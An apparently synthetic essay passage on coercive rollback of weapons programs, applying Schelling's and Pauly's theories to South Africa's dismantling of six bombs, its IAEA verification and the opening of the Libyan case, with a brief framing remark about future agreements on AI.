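# Reversing completed weapons programs under economic pressure: South Africa, Libya, North Korea, Iran and the case of AI

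## What it means to reverse a finished program

Economic sanctions are penalties, such as trade bans, asset freezes and exclusion from the international banking system, that states impose to change another state's behavior. Governments have used them against nuclear weapons programs for decades, mostly to stop a program from growing. Sometimes the target state already has the forbidden capability, or much of it, and the aim is to make the state surrender or dismantle what it has, which specialists call rollback.

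Four states have faced demands to give up a weapons program while under heavy economic pressure. South Africa took apart six bombs, Libya handed over an unfinished program, Iran accepted limits that later collapsed, and North Korea kept its weapons. These cases bear on whether economic pressure can make a state give up a capability it already has, and under what conditions. The same question may arise over artificial intelligence if a state trains a system that an international agreement forbids and other states want the result undone. No binding international limit on the most advanced AI exists, so for now the evidence has to come from cases like these.

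### Deterrence and compellence

The coercer is the state that applies the pressure, and the target is the state under pressure. Coercion differs from plain force in that it relies on the target to act. Sanctions cannot dismantle a bomb, so the target has to do it. Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, notes that military professionals dislike the idea that coercion needs the enemy's cooperation, however reluctant.

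In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished two kinds of coercive threat. Deterrence is meant to keep an adversary from starting something. The other kind, which he called "compellence", is meant to make an adversary act or undo what it has already done. He explained the difference with cars. A driver who parks across a road only has to sit there, since anyone who wants to get through must choose to crash. A driver who wants the parked car gone has to approach so fast that only the parked driver can prevent the collision, which is much harder to arrange.

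To force a rollback, the coercer has to move first and often has to keep hurting the target until it acts, so the coercer must also be able to bear the pressure for as long as it takes. The demand needs a deadline that leaves time to comply. A demand to stop is clear, but a government told to reverse its nuclear program may fairly ask how far it must go, and whether that means closing a plant, shipping out material, handing over designs or letting inspectors examine its past work.

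Giving in is also more visible once the weapons exist. A state that never builds a bomb can say it never wanted one, but the Soviet Union could hardly have claimed in 1962 that it was already planning to remove its missiles from Cuba.

Compellence by economic means is still possible. Schelling gives an example from June 1945, when French troops had occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans and threatened to treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left the Aosta Valley, and it left. But the French depended completely on those supplies, and they were withdrawing from territory rather than giving up a weapon.

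Mueller (2022) agrees that compellence tends to be harder than deterrence, partly because policies have inertia, but treats the two as ends of a continuum, since a threat that aims to halt an invasion could count as either. A demand that a state freeze its uranium enrichment also sits somewhere in the middle, while a demand that it dismantle its bombs is about as far toward the compellent end as one can get.

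### How finished is finished?

A nuclear weapons program goes through roughly five stages:

1. **Know-how.** Trained people, weapon designs, and usually a research reactor.
2. **A plant that can make weapon material.** An enrichment plant raises the share of the isotope U-235 in uranium. A reprocessing plant separates plutonium from used reactor fuel.
3. **The material itself.** Highly enriched uranium (HEU) has at least 20 percent U-235, and weapons normally use about 90 percent. The time a state would need to make enough for one bomb is its breakout time.
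4. **A device** that explodes.
5. **An arsenal** of weapons that aircraft or missiles can deliver.

The four states stood at different points on this ladder when the pressure on them was heaviest. In *The Art of Coercion* (2025), which covers three of them in detail, the political scientist Reid Pauly dates the most severe threats against South Africa to the second half of the 1980s, by which time it was building bombs. He describes Libya's program as far less advanced and short of technical breakthroughs, and Iran's as able to make large quantities of weapon material. North Korea had carried out six nuclear tests, including one of a thermonuclear device, and had flown missiles with the range to reach the continental United States.

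| State | Period of heavy pressure | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 1985–88 | Bombs, six by the end |
| Libya | 2003 | Know-how and equipment, no working enrichment plant |
| Iran | Years before the 2015 deal | Working enrichment plants, no device |
| North Korea | From 2017 | Tested weapons and long-range missiles |

(Iran came under heavy pressure again after 2018, with a program that was moving further up the ladder.)

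Of the four countries, only South Africa and North Korea had bombs, so "completed" has to be a matter of degree. On the strictest reading, there are almost no cases to study. Walker (2020) observes that several states abandoned programs before they were complete but that no fully fledged nuclear weapon state has given up its weapons. South Africa fits that claim only if a state with six secret bombs was not "fully fledged", which is arguable. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up bombs, but they had inherited them from the Soviet Union rather than built them.

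Rollback can remove plants, material and bombs, but the people who built them still know how. Levite uses "nuclear hedging" for a strategy between pursuing a weapon and rolling a program back, in which the state stops short of a bomb but keeps the option open. Pauly counts a retreat to hedging as a concession, along with closing a facility or letting inspectors in. That definition is reasonable for judging whether pressure changed behavior at all, but it is too generous for judging whether pressure can undo a finished program, and success rates based on it need discounting when used for that purpose.

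### The target's choice

The illustration below uses a few symbols to make the target's position easier to see. It is not a published model, though its elements are close to those Pauly lists in describing what he calls the concession gamble.

Let V be the value of the program to the government that has it, and S the cost of the punishment. Let p be the chance of punishment if the government refuses, and q the chance of punishment if it complies. The coercer may also offer a reward worth R, which arrives with probability r. Refusing is then worth V − pS, because the government keeps the program and runs the risk of punishment. Complying is worth −qS + rR, because the program is gone, the punishment may come anyway, and the reward may or may not turn up. The government complies when the second quantity is larger than the first, which rearranges to:

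(p − q)S + rR > V

The important term is p − q, because even a severe and certain punishment puts pressure on the target only to the extent that the target can avoid it by giving in.

Suppose that the program is worth 40, the punishment costs 100, the chance of punishment after refusal is 0.8, and nobody offers a reward.

| | S | p | q | (p − q)S | V | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak assurance | 100 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 30 | 40 | Refuses |
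| Strong assurance | 100 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 60 | 40 | Complies |
| Harsher threat | 120 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 24 | 40 | Refuses |

The threat is the same in the first two rows. The target refuses when it estimates the chance of being punished after complying, q, at 0.5, and complies when it estimates q at 0.2. The threshold is q = 0.4.

In the last row, the coercer raises the cost of the punishment by a fifth, which also makes the target more doubtful that the punishment would ever stop. Leverage drops from 30 to 24. A harsher threat doesn't always reduce leverage, because it may also convince the target that refusal will bring punishment, which raises p. But p would have to reach 0.85 just to restore the old leverage and more than 0.93 to produce compliance. A coercer whose threats the target already believes can't raise p much.

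Pauly's closing chapter, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, includes a case where q was close to p. In May 2017 hackers with links to North Korea used the WannaCry virus to lock the files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 from each victim. The harm was real and the ransom was low, but victims had little reason to think that paying would get their files back. After a week only about three hundred had paid.

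In the rule, lifting sanctions belongs under q rather than R, because it ends a punishment instead of giving a reward. Pauly complains that much of the literature treats it roughly as a reward. The distinction matters in practice because a coercer can offer generous aid and still leave the target convinced that the sanctions will stay. In the first row of the table the shortfall is 10, so a reward worth 25 with an even chance of delivery would close it. Pauly is skeptical of this route because side payments don't address the target's reasons for suspicion.

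The rule simplifies in ways that matter for finished programs. It treats V and q as separate, but a bomb may be what deters enemies from attacking, so giving it up may raise q. Pauly's example of a concession that weakened the side that made it is Czechoslovakia, which lost its border fortifications when it ceded the Sudetenland to Germany in 1938. The size of the demand also matters, because if the coercer's real aim is to remove the government, that government would lose everything by complying and there may be no bargain to strike. The rule also treats a government as a single decision-maker. Schelling pointed out that the people most sensitive to a threat may not be in charge, so compliance may have to wait until power shifts inside the state. The rule can describe the new leaders' calculation, but it doesn't explain how they came to power.

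### The assurance dilemma

The chance of punishment after compliance depends on what Pauly calls coercive assurance, the coercer's promise, spoken or not, that the pain will stop if the target complies. Schelling had already written in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that suffering has to appear contingent on the victim's behavior, and that the prospect of certain death "gives him no choice". But Schelling and most of those who followed him focused far more on how to make threats believable. A common assumption was that assurance would follow automatically, because punishing also burdens the coercer, which has no reason to continue once it has what it wanted.

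Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* and then in the book, disputes that assumption. He argues that making a coercer's threat more credible makes its promise of restraint less credible, and vice versa, which he calls the assurance dilemma. A coercer that gives up its means of punishment can believably promise not to use it, but can no longer make a believable threat. Building up military strength or passing sanctions laws makes the threat more convincing and the promise less so.

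Some coercers are insincere. They may want a war and use negotiations as cover, or want to make an example of someone. After Cambodia seized the American ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, Henry Kissinger argued for air strikes even once the crew was free. Pauly's more interesting argument is about coercers that mean to keep their word but may still fail to.

One reason is that coercers usually want several things at once. If the same sanctions punish a nuclear program and human rights abuses, giving up the program brings no relief. A dispute over one issue can also undo a deal on another. In August 2023 the United States agreed to release $6 billion of Iranian oil money in exchange for five American detainees. The prisoners came home in September and the money moved to Qatar. Then Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel, and the United States pressed Qatar to freeze the funds again before Iran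 had touched any of them. Pauly's remedy is to tie each demand to its own punishment, so that the coercer can lift one punishment without settling the other demands.

Coercers also rarely act alone. Sanctions do more damage when more countries join, and a president may need the legislature to pass them, but any added partner might keep punishing the target after the others have settled. In 2017, for example, the US Congress passed a law restricting the president's power to lift sanctions on Russia. Pauly calls partners who want more than the main coercer does "spoilers". The main coercer can buy them off, bind them, or exclude them from the negotiations. A target that sees this happening also learns something about the coercer's intentions, because a coercer that secretly wanted to punish would have little reason to make the effort.

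The last problem is the one most specific to secret weapons. To give up a hidden program, a state has to admit to it, and the admission may reveal more than the coercer knew. The coercer might then raise its demands or conclude that the state is dishonest. Pauly credits Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer with a version of this idea, the "cheater's dilemma", in which confessing deepens the suspicion that the state is still hiding something. The remedy is for the coercer to show what it already knows, because a state, like a suspect under interrogation, will more readily admit to what the other side can prove.

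A promise to lift sanctions is harder to believe than a promise not to attack. During talks under a military threat, the attack usually hasn't begun, so the coercer only has to promise not to start it. Sanctions are already in force, so the coercer has to promise to act, and then get its legislature, allies and banks to act too.

Pauly's most striking example of economic pressure failing is the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941. Japan got about 80 percent of its oil from the United States. When Japan offered concessions in late August and early September, Roosevelt added two conditions. Pauly says Japan was ready to comply again in November, but on November 26 it received ten more demands. Japanese leaders concluded that the embargo would stay whatever they did, and chose war. Pauly grants that no theory of coercion fully explains that decision by a militarist government. Still, the embargo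 was about as severe as economic pressure gets, and it is not clear that a harsher one would have helped.

The evidence for Pauly's theory is careful but limited. Pauly rates the credibility of threats and assurances as low, medium or high at the moments when each government was deciding what to do, relying where possible on what its leaders said at the time. These ratings require a lot of judgment, and they cover only South Africa, Libya, Iran and Iraq, not North Korea. Some episodes also fit the theory only loosely. Pauly himself says South Africa disarmed for reasons largely unrelated to coercive assurance, and Iran scaled back its weapons work in 2003 although nobody had tried to reassure it. The Iranian case is consistent with the rule above, since a very large S makes even a small gap between p and q worth acting on, but it shows that coercion does not always fail when assurance is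 weak.

### An experimental test

The survey experiment in Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro's *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* can vary the coercer's strength or record while holding everything else fixed, which historical cases rarely allow. The paper starts from a framework much like Pauly's, in which power makes threats more credible and assurances less so, leaving its overall effect on the target uncertain. It adds that a reputation for restraint, earned by keeping past bargains and not making further demands, should make a strong state's assurances more believable without weakening its threats.

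In March 2018 the researchers presented a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans with a fictional crisis set in 2025. China demands that the United States recognize its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. If Washington refuses, China will harass American forces in the area. Respondents played a policy adviser. The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and whether China had honored a territorial deal with Vietnam for five years or pressed Vietnam for further concessions. Respondents then estimated how likely China was to make trouble if the United States refused and how likely if it gave in, which are roughly p and q, and said how firmly the United States should resist.

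Chinese superiority raised the credibility of the threat by about 0.40 points on a five-point scale and lowered the credibility of the assurance by about 0.18. A record of restraint raised the credibility of the assurance by 0.34, barely changed that of the threat, and made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist. Respondents therefore judged the threat and the assurance separately, and the credibility of the assurance, which Pauly says coercers neglect, affected what they were prepared to concede.

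In the experiment, Chinese superiority made respondents less willing to resist overall, because it raised the credibility of the threat more than it lowered the credibility of the assurance. The stronger threat therefore did not backfire. Cebul and colleagues note that the typical respondent thought China only about as likely as not to follow through, which left room for the threat to become more credible. They suggest that a stronger threat could backfire where the target already believes it, but this remains a conjecture. The experiment is also limited as evidence about a government deciding whether to scrap its own bombs, since its respondents were ordinary Americans reading about islands that another country administers. The researchers got similar results from a subset of respondents who more closely resembled policymakers, which slightly eases this concern.

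A state that has lived under sanctions for years is probably closer to the conjectured case than to the one in the survey. It is already being punished, so it doesn't have to guess whether refusal will bring punishment. With p near 1, a coercer can still make the sanctions harsher or offer something in return for compliance, but the only probability of punishment it can still change is the one that follows compliance.

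## South Africa builds six bombs and dismantles them, 1977–1993

South Africa is the only state to have destroyed a nuclear arsenal it built itself, and it did so under broad economic sanctions. The case is some evidence that economic pressure can reverse a finished weapons program, but it is hard to tell how much the sanctions affected the decision to give up the bomb. Most of them punished apartheid, the system of racial segregation and white minority rule, and the government moved to end both apartheid and the bomb program in the same month, February 1990.

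### The program and its purpose

South Africa mined large amounts of uranium, and the United States supplied it with a research reactor, SAFARI-1, and trained its scientists. In 1971 a minister approved secret research on nuclear explosives, officially for use in mining, and the state began to build a pilot enrichment plant, the Y-plant, which was in full operation by March 1977.

South African officials have disagreed about when the country's nuclear program became a weapons program. According to *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999), F. W. de Klerk, the president who ended the program, dated the change to 1974, the head of the state nuclear agency to 1977, and officials of Armscor, the state arms company, to October 1978. The date matters because American pressure over the program began in 1975, so it can't have provoked the decision to build weapons if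 de Klerk's date is right.

The bombs were gun-type devices, a simple design that fires one piece of HEU into another. The state nuclear agency, later called the Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC), completed the first in November 1979, intended only for a demonstration test. Armscor then took over. In December 1982 it finished a bomb that an aircraft could carry, and it finished four more between 1987 and 1989. A seventh had its uranium core and some other parts when work stopped. Waldo Stumpf (1995), who ran the AEC and chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, put the cost of the whole program at under 680 million rand, about $200 million at the exchange rate of the time.

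The government wanted the bombs because it felt surrounded and alone. Portugal gave up Angola and Mozambique in 1975. South African troops entered the Angolan civil war with secret American support, which Congress then cut off. Cuba sent troops to support the other side, eventually 50,000 of them.

South Africa's strategy for using the bombs had three steps. At first, it would neither confirm nor deny having them. If Soviet-backed forces threatened its territory, it would tell the United States about them in private. If no help came, it would announce the weapons or test one. P. W. Botha, who led the country from 1978 to 1989, expected that "the Yanks will come running". The bombs were therefore worth having only while South Africa faced an outside threat that might bring in the Americans.

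### Fuel cut-offs and the Kalahari crisis

The main foreign demand was that South Africa join the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). All members except the five recognized nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. They also put all their nuclear material under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards, which consist of inspections and accounting.

The United States first cut off reactor fuel, ending supplies to SAFARI-1 in 1975 and 1976 and keeping South Africa's advance payment until 1981. The 1978 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act then barred nuclear exports to countries without full safeguards, even under existing contracts. South Africa's power company already had uranium in the United States that had been enriched for its Koeberg power station. The American government refused to let the uranium leave the country but still demanded payment for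 enriching it.

In *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program*, Pabian (1995) gives the official South African figure for the resulting loss as 57 million rand, about $30 million. He adds that South Africa had to build its own plants for enriching and fabricating reactor fuel, which it would not otherwise have needed. Both reactors were already open to IAEA inspectors, so these penalties fell on the civilian part of the program, while the Y-plant kept operating. Stumpf argues that the fuel cut-off deprived the United States of what little leverage it had and probably pushed South Africa toward the bomb. He ran the agency that suffered the penalties, so he is not a neutral judge, but there was in fact little nuclear trade left to threaten after 1976.

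The sharpest confrontation came in August 1977, after Soviet satellites photographed a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert and Moscow told Washington. On August 18 the American ambassador warned that a test, or any further step toward a bomb, would have the most serious consequences for relations. France threatened to withhold fuel from the Koeberg nuclear power plant. South African ministers denied everything until the Americans showed them photographs. President Carter, who mainly wanted to prevent a test, wrote on a memo that the South Africans could lie about their plans if it let them save face. Within days South Africa called off a planned trial of a device containing no highly enriched uranium and pledged that it did not intend to develop nuclear explosives.

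The threat kept South Africa from testing but did not stop the program. Pauly's chapter, *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, attributes this failure to a lack of assurance that South Africa would be spared punishment if it complied. The South African embassy in Washington reported that American policy toward white-ruled southern Africa had so much momentum that even a change of heart by Carter could hardly slow it. André Buys, who later led Armscor's work on nuclear strategy, recalled the choice: "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty." In April 1978 Botha, then defense minister, approved plans for producing nuclear weapons.

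The government had already gone a long way toward a bomb before the crisis, so the pressure did not necessarily cause it to build one. Workers had completed the first test shaft in 1976, and Botha had asked for those plans in July 1977, a month before the crisis. Buys was also describing the choice years afterward. The crisis probably settled any remaining doubts.

### Sanctions with two purposes

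Governments were meanwhile punishing South Africa for apartheid, and this campaign became hard to separate from the one against its nuclear program. In 1977 the IAEA's board gave South Africa's seat to Egypt under a resolution that condemned apartheid. That November the UN Security Council imposed a binding arms embargo that also barred states from helping South Africa make nuclear weapons.

| Measure | Main target | Nuclear demand on South Africa |
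|---|---|---|
| US reactor fuel cut-off, from 1975–76 | The bomb | Join the NPT |
| US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, 1978 | The bomb | Accept full safeguards |
| UN arms embargo, 1977 | Apartheid | None as a condition, though it barred outside help with weapons |
| Foreign creditors call in loans, 1985 | South Africa's finances | None that Pauly records |
| US Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act, 1986: general sanctions | Apartheid | None |
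| The same act: ban on nuclear trade | Both | Join the NPT |

The measures that did the most economic damage had little or nothing to do with the bomb. In the debt crisis of 1985, foreign creditors called in their loans and the government imposed capital controls to keep money in the country. Pauly cites an estimate that financial sanctions cost South Africa between $15 billion and $27 billion. The economy grew by about 1.6 percent a year from 1975 to 1991 while the population grew by 3 percent, although sanctions were surely not the only reason for the slow growth.

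President Reagan tried for a while to keep the nuclear dispute separate from the one over apartheid. In 1981 he let South Africa obtain fuel for Koeberg from other suppliers, and South Africa promised not to test a bomb without first consulting Washington. Congress wanted more pressure over apartheid, and in 1986 it passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over his veto. That year an American envoy told the foreign minister, Pik Botha, that relief from the broader sanctions would depend on political reform, so joining the NPT could at best have restored nuclear trade.

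### The government keeps building

On September 3, 1985, a cabinet committee met to reconsider the weapons program. Its members included the finance minister, and the debt crisis gave them a strong reason to save money. They dropped plans to make plutonium but kept the target of seven bombs and approved 36 million rand for new and improved weapons facilities. According to Pauly, they were never willing to consider signing the NPT.

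Stumpf describes this review as possibly the first sign of the later turnaround. That seems generous, since P. W. Botha had already approved seven bombs in 1979, and the program's annual budget rose from about 10 million rand in the early 1980s to between 20 and 25 million by the end of the decade. Inflation was above 15 percent by then, so much of the increase was only nominal, but the government was plainly not winding the program down. Economic pressure seems to have cut some future projects but not the planned bombs.

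For the next three years South Africa used talk of joining the NPT to hold off further penalties. The committee that directed the program had already decided to drag out negotiations with the IAEA. In 1987 the agency's board voted 22 to 12 to suspend South Africa. Botha then announced that he was ready to negotiate over the treaty, and the agency put off the decision. In the second half of 1988, workers reopened one of the Kalahari test shafts and built a shed over it. Pabian explains that this was a precaution in case the new ceasefire in Angola collapsed.

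By September 1988, some officials doubted the bomb's value. Van Wyk and Möser (2019), in *1989 in South(ern) Africa*, describe an unsigned foreign ministry memo from that month. Its author argued that the bomb had failed to deter South Africa's enemies and had brought more pressure and isolation, and that even confirming its existence might provoke the superpowers into a pre-emptive strike. The memo is good evidence that sanctions strengthened the doubters' side of an internal argument, though that side did not win while Botha was in charge.

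### De Klerk reverses course

Botha had a stroke in January 1989, and de Klerk became president that September. Within weeks, according to Stumpf, de Klerk told a small group of ministers and officials that he meant to make South Africa a respected country again by bringing in full democracy, dismantling the bombs and joining the NPT. He had already decided to disarm and asked the officials how to do it. He approved their plan in November.

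The Y-plant shut down on February 1, 1990. The next day de Klerk announced that he would release Nelson Mandela and legalize the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement. On February 26 he gave the written order to dismantle the bombs.

The team began dismantling the first bomb in July. De Klerk chose to have them take apart one complete bomb at a time, although it would have been quicker to remove half of every bomb before going back for the rest. As Barletta and Ellington point out, this left South Africa with a deterrent until the last bomb was gone. A retired physicist audited the work. The team had essentially finished by the end of June 1991, and the last HEU went back to the AEC on the night of September 5.

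South Africa joined the NPT on July 10, 1991, and signed its safeguards agreement on September 16. The Mail & Guardian's *SA the only country to have dismantled its nuclear weapons capability* (2021) attributes the delay partly to fear of a right-wing coup and a revolt by conservative voters. De Klerk used the time to bring neighboring states into the treaty, so that joining would look less like surrender to foreign pressure.

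President Bush lifted the general sanctions of the Anti-Apartheid Act on the same day that South Africa joined the treaty, but none of the act's conditions for lifting them concerned nuclear weapons. The act set five conditions: freeing political prisoners, ending the state of emergency, legalizing political parties, repealing two apartheid laws and starting negotiations on democracy. De Klerk had met them all by June. When Bush lifted the sanctions, de Klerk had not yet admitted that the bombs had existed.

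The government deliberately concealed the bombs. In November 1989 the AEC warned that even three years of cleaning would probably not remove every trace of weapons-grade uranium from the Y-plant. It suggested admitting to the uranium but denying the bombs, and de Klerk agreed. Stumpf later explained that the government had feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq, but those began only in 1991. Fear of such inspections can explain why the government stayed silent when it joined the NPT, but not why it had already decided to conceal the bombs. The plan also fits poorly with Stumpf's claim that South Africa had accepted a policy of openness even before it joined.

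In October 1991 South Africa declared a few hundred kilograms of weapons-grade uranium and no weapons. The inspectors did not ask what the uranium had been for. "They never asked us, so we never had to lie," Stumpf recalled. The Institute for Science and International Security reports that the inspectors soon suspected a weapons program. But the NPT covers what a state has from the day it joins, so South Africa had no duty to explain what it had done before.

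De Klerk disclosed the program to parliament on March 24, 1993, a year after white voters had backed his reforms in a referendum. In the week before the speech, officials destroyed the program's documents on his orders. One member of parliament called him a traitor, and another opposition politician said he had left the country powerless. De Klerk had avoided the problem of confessing to a hidden program, which is part of Pauly's assurance dilemma, by waiting until all the bombs had been dismantled.

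### Why de Klerk did it

The end of the Angolan war explains the timing of disarmament fairly well. The ceasefire came in August 1988, and on December 22 Angola, Cuba and South Africa signed an agreement on Cuban withdrawal and Namibian independence. De Klerk decided to disarm nine months later, and he told parliament in 1993 that the deterrent had become superfluous. But Botha had stayed president until August 1989 without stopping the program, which built another bomb that year. In a 2017 interview with Möser, de Klerk said that the new situation had left potential opponents without arguments for keeping the weapons. His remark seems to explain why nobody stopped him better than it explains why he acted.

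De Klerk also cited the fall of the Berlin Wall and the collapse of Soviet communism as reasons to disarm, as does the FW de Klerk Foundation's *On the 30th anniversary of decision to dismantle nuclear programme* (2023). He already wanted to disarm when the Wall fell on November 9, 1989, and had announced that aim to his officials about two months earlier. Its fall may have made him more confident.

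The record better supports the explanation that South Africa disarmed to end its isolation. De Klerk gave this reason at the September 1989 meeting, and Pik Botha had urged him to release Mandela and give up the bombs to improve the country's standing. Babbage (2004), in *White Elephants*, objects that ending apartheid would have been enough to satisfy the West. The five conditions in the American act support her objection on the general sanctions, but they did not cover nuclear trade or South Africa's position in the IAEA. South Africa needed to join the NPT to improve both, and it could not join as a non-nuclear state while it still had six bombs.

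Babbage argues that de Klerk dismantled the bombs to "tie the hands" of a future ANC government. She borrows the idea from the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, who argued that governments sometimes make international commitments to bind their successors at home. She says the approaching change of government explains the hurry to destroy the arsenal, and the end of an outside threat does not, because a small secret arsenal cost little to keep. She also quotes de Klerk's assurance in 1993 that "this country will never be able to get the nuclear device again".

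De Klerk never said that he gave up the bombs to keep them from an ANC government. Stumpf denied that this was "the factor", though he added that handing over nuclear weapons would have made an already difficult transition harder. Niel Barnard, then the intelligence chief, called it an important reason and said he had worried about Mandela's closeness to Libya's Muammar Gaddafi. These are all later recollections by people with reputations to protect. Van Wyk and Möser cite better evidence, a record of a lunch with AEC officials on November 14, 1989, at which the AEC wanted to join the NPT quickly because of a possible ANC takeover. People inside the program were therefore considering that possibility in the month that de Klerk approved the plan, whether or not he was.

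The HEU stayed in the country, which is awkward for Babbage's account. The government put it under safeguards, and it was later used to make medical isotopes. If the main fear was an ANC bomb, keeping the uranium was a large risk, although Babbage mentions reports that the AEC had tried to sell it abroad before the 1994 election.

The case for sanctions as a direct cause is weaker. Some scholars claim that the United States threatened to treat South Africa as a hostile nation unless it disarmed, but Babbage notes that much of this comes from a single academic, Renfrew Christie. Pabian found that Christie had relied on a wrong date in a related argument. Christie thought that the shed over the Kalahari shaft might have frightened the great powers into ending the Angolan war, but workers built it after the ceasefire.

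Möser's book *Disarming Apartheid* (2024) draws on extensive archives and interviews. Pauly cites Möser's finding that the American, British and Soviet representatives who met South Africa in December 1989 could offer it little in return for joining the NPT while apartheid remained. At a cabinet retreat the same month, de Klerk argued for political negotiations, saying that South Africa could hold out against sanctions for another ten or fifteen years but should not try. He had approved the dismantling plan the month before.

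Pauly attributes the years of defiance to the lack of assurance, but the final decision mainly to the end of apartheid. This seems right. Under the compliance rule, giving up the bomb alone would have left q, the chance of further punishment, almost as high as p. By late 1989 the program's value, V, had also fallen, because the Cubans were leaving and de Klerk was preparing for negotiations in which his party might lose power. Sanctions may well have helped to end apartheid and so, indirectly, the bomb program, but there is little sign that they could have ended the program while the government meant to keep apartheid.

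### Looking for missing uranium

South Africa had destroyed its bombs before any inspector arrived, so the IAEA had to find out whether the uranium it declared was all that it had ever made. Specialists call this a completeness investigation. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes how the inspectors went about it. They began with the fact that an enrichment plant neither creates nor destroys U-235. Over the life of the plant, therefore:

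U-235 in the natural uranium fed in = U-235 in the enriched product + U-235 in the depleted leftovers + losses

If South Africa had hidden some HEU, the right-hand side should be smaller than the left. This was hard to check because the depleted uranium left over from enrichment was worth so little that nobody had measured it accurately. It filled more than 270 cylinders and contained far more U-235 in total than the HEU did.

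Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the cylinders held 1,000 kilograms of U-235 and the estimate could be off by 5 percent. The uncertainty would be 50 kilograms, more than the amount in South Africa's first bomb, which contained about 44. The calculation could therefore balance even if a bomb were missing.

In September 1992 the inspectors reported no evidence that the declaration was incomplete, but the figures did not balance for either the Y-plant or the larger plant that made reactor fuel. They went back four times and worked through the Y-plant's history with AEC staff. An accident in August 1979 had stopped the withdrawal of HEU for almost two years, and the plant had spent part of 1986 making low-enriched fuel for Koeberg. Once the inspectors better understood these periods and the chemical losses, most of the gap at the Y-plant disappeared.

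They also estimated the most HEU the plant could have produced, given when it was running and how well. They examined many thousands of operating records, and the result was consistent with the declared amount. This check depended less on the badly measured cylinders, but it required the records to be genuine, and the AEC handed over sample originals along with thousands of copies.

After de Klerk's speech, weapons experts joined the team, and the inspectors could trace the uranium into the bombs and back out. The AEC had supplied the HEU and Armscor had shaped it, and both had kept records. The inspectors compared these records and concluded that all the HEU had come back. They also checked the bombs' construction logbooks against lists of dismantled parts and the serial numbers on the remaining pieces.

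The records had gaps. Neither organization had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the experimental devices, because they considered it ordinary metal. Nobody had documented the dismantling of the demonstration device's non-nuclear parts. The loss of the program's papers mattered less than one might expect, because the plant's operating records and the HEU accounts survived. The inspectors wanted the remaining design drawings destroyed, along with any parts that would help someone build another bomb. Their standard was that rebuilding a destroyed part should be no quicker or cheaper than starting again.

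South Africa's cooperation mattered throughout. The government offered access to any place at any time "within reason", and AEC staff could explain why the plant had behaved as it did. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, of the IAEA's safeguards department, stress how much the work needed South African help with closed plants and old archives. Even so, Stumpf complained of unnecessary international pressure that might have derailed the process in other circumstances.

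In September 1993 the IAEA judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the declared highly enriched uranium matched what the Y-plant could have made. The figures for the reactor-fuel plant still did not balance. According to Pauly, the remaining doubts concerned waste drums whose U-235 content South Africa had estimated from averages instead of measuring. Checking the estimates meant opening and measuring every drum, and the agency did not conclude until 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

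## Libya gives up its programs in 2003 and its ruler falls in 2011

On December 19, 2003, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs and its longer-range missiles. It had not built a nuclear bomb, so it gave up much less than South Africa had. But the case is a more direct test of economic pressure, because the United States had by then tied its remaining sanctions to Libya's weapons and was negotiating with Libya about those weapons. Eight years later, NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, the ruler who had made the deal.

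### What Libya had

Gaddafi took power in a coup in 1969 and began trying to get a nuclear bomb the next year. According to *They Will Laugh at Us*, the Libya chapter of Pauly's book, his envoys tried to buy one from China, Pakistan and India, and all three refused. He also gave Pakistan between $100 million and $500 million for its own program in return for "full access", but seems to have received only training for some of his staff. Libya ratified the NPT in 1975 because the Soviet Union would not otherwise supply a research reactor. IAEA experts who came to help with the civilian program found expensive equipment idle for lack of trained people.

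Libya's later purchases came mostly from A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist who ran a black market in enrichment technology. His network sold gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) gives the agency's fullest account of what Libya received.

| Item | What Libya had | What it lacked |
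|---|---|---|
| Older centrifuges | 20 complete machines and parts for 200 more | A finished cascade, the linked group of machines that does the enriching |
| Newer centrifuges | Two machines, and many parts from an order for 10,000 | The rotating parts for the rest |
| Uranium hexafluoride | About 2 tonnes | A plant that could make more |
| Warhead | Design and manufacturing documents | The ability to make the components |

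Libya never enriched any uranium. Its 2 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, if made from natural uranium, contained just under 10 kilograms of U-235, less than a quarter of the amount in South Africa's first bomb. Libya had discussed buying 20 tonnes of hexafluoride.

Libya's other weapons were further along. Jentleson and Whytock report in *Who "Won" Libya?* that a plant at Rabta made about 100 tonnes of blister agents and nerve gas within two years of its completion in 1988. Libya also had Scud-B missiles and, with North Korean help, a secret production line for the longer-range Scud-C.

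Scholars disagree about how seriously to take the nuclear program. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Libyan officials in 2005 and 2006, has described it as more a plan than a program. The political scientist Jacques Hymans wrote that the fine print on Gaddafi's purchases read "some assembly required". Pauly accepts that Libya's scientists struggled, but argues that Gaddafi thought the program was real and advancing. Gaddafi was still spending heavily on it in 2002, which he probably wouldn't have done if he had thought it was a sham.

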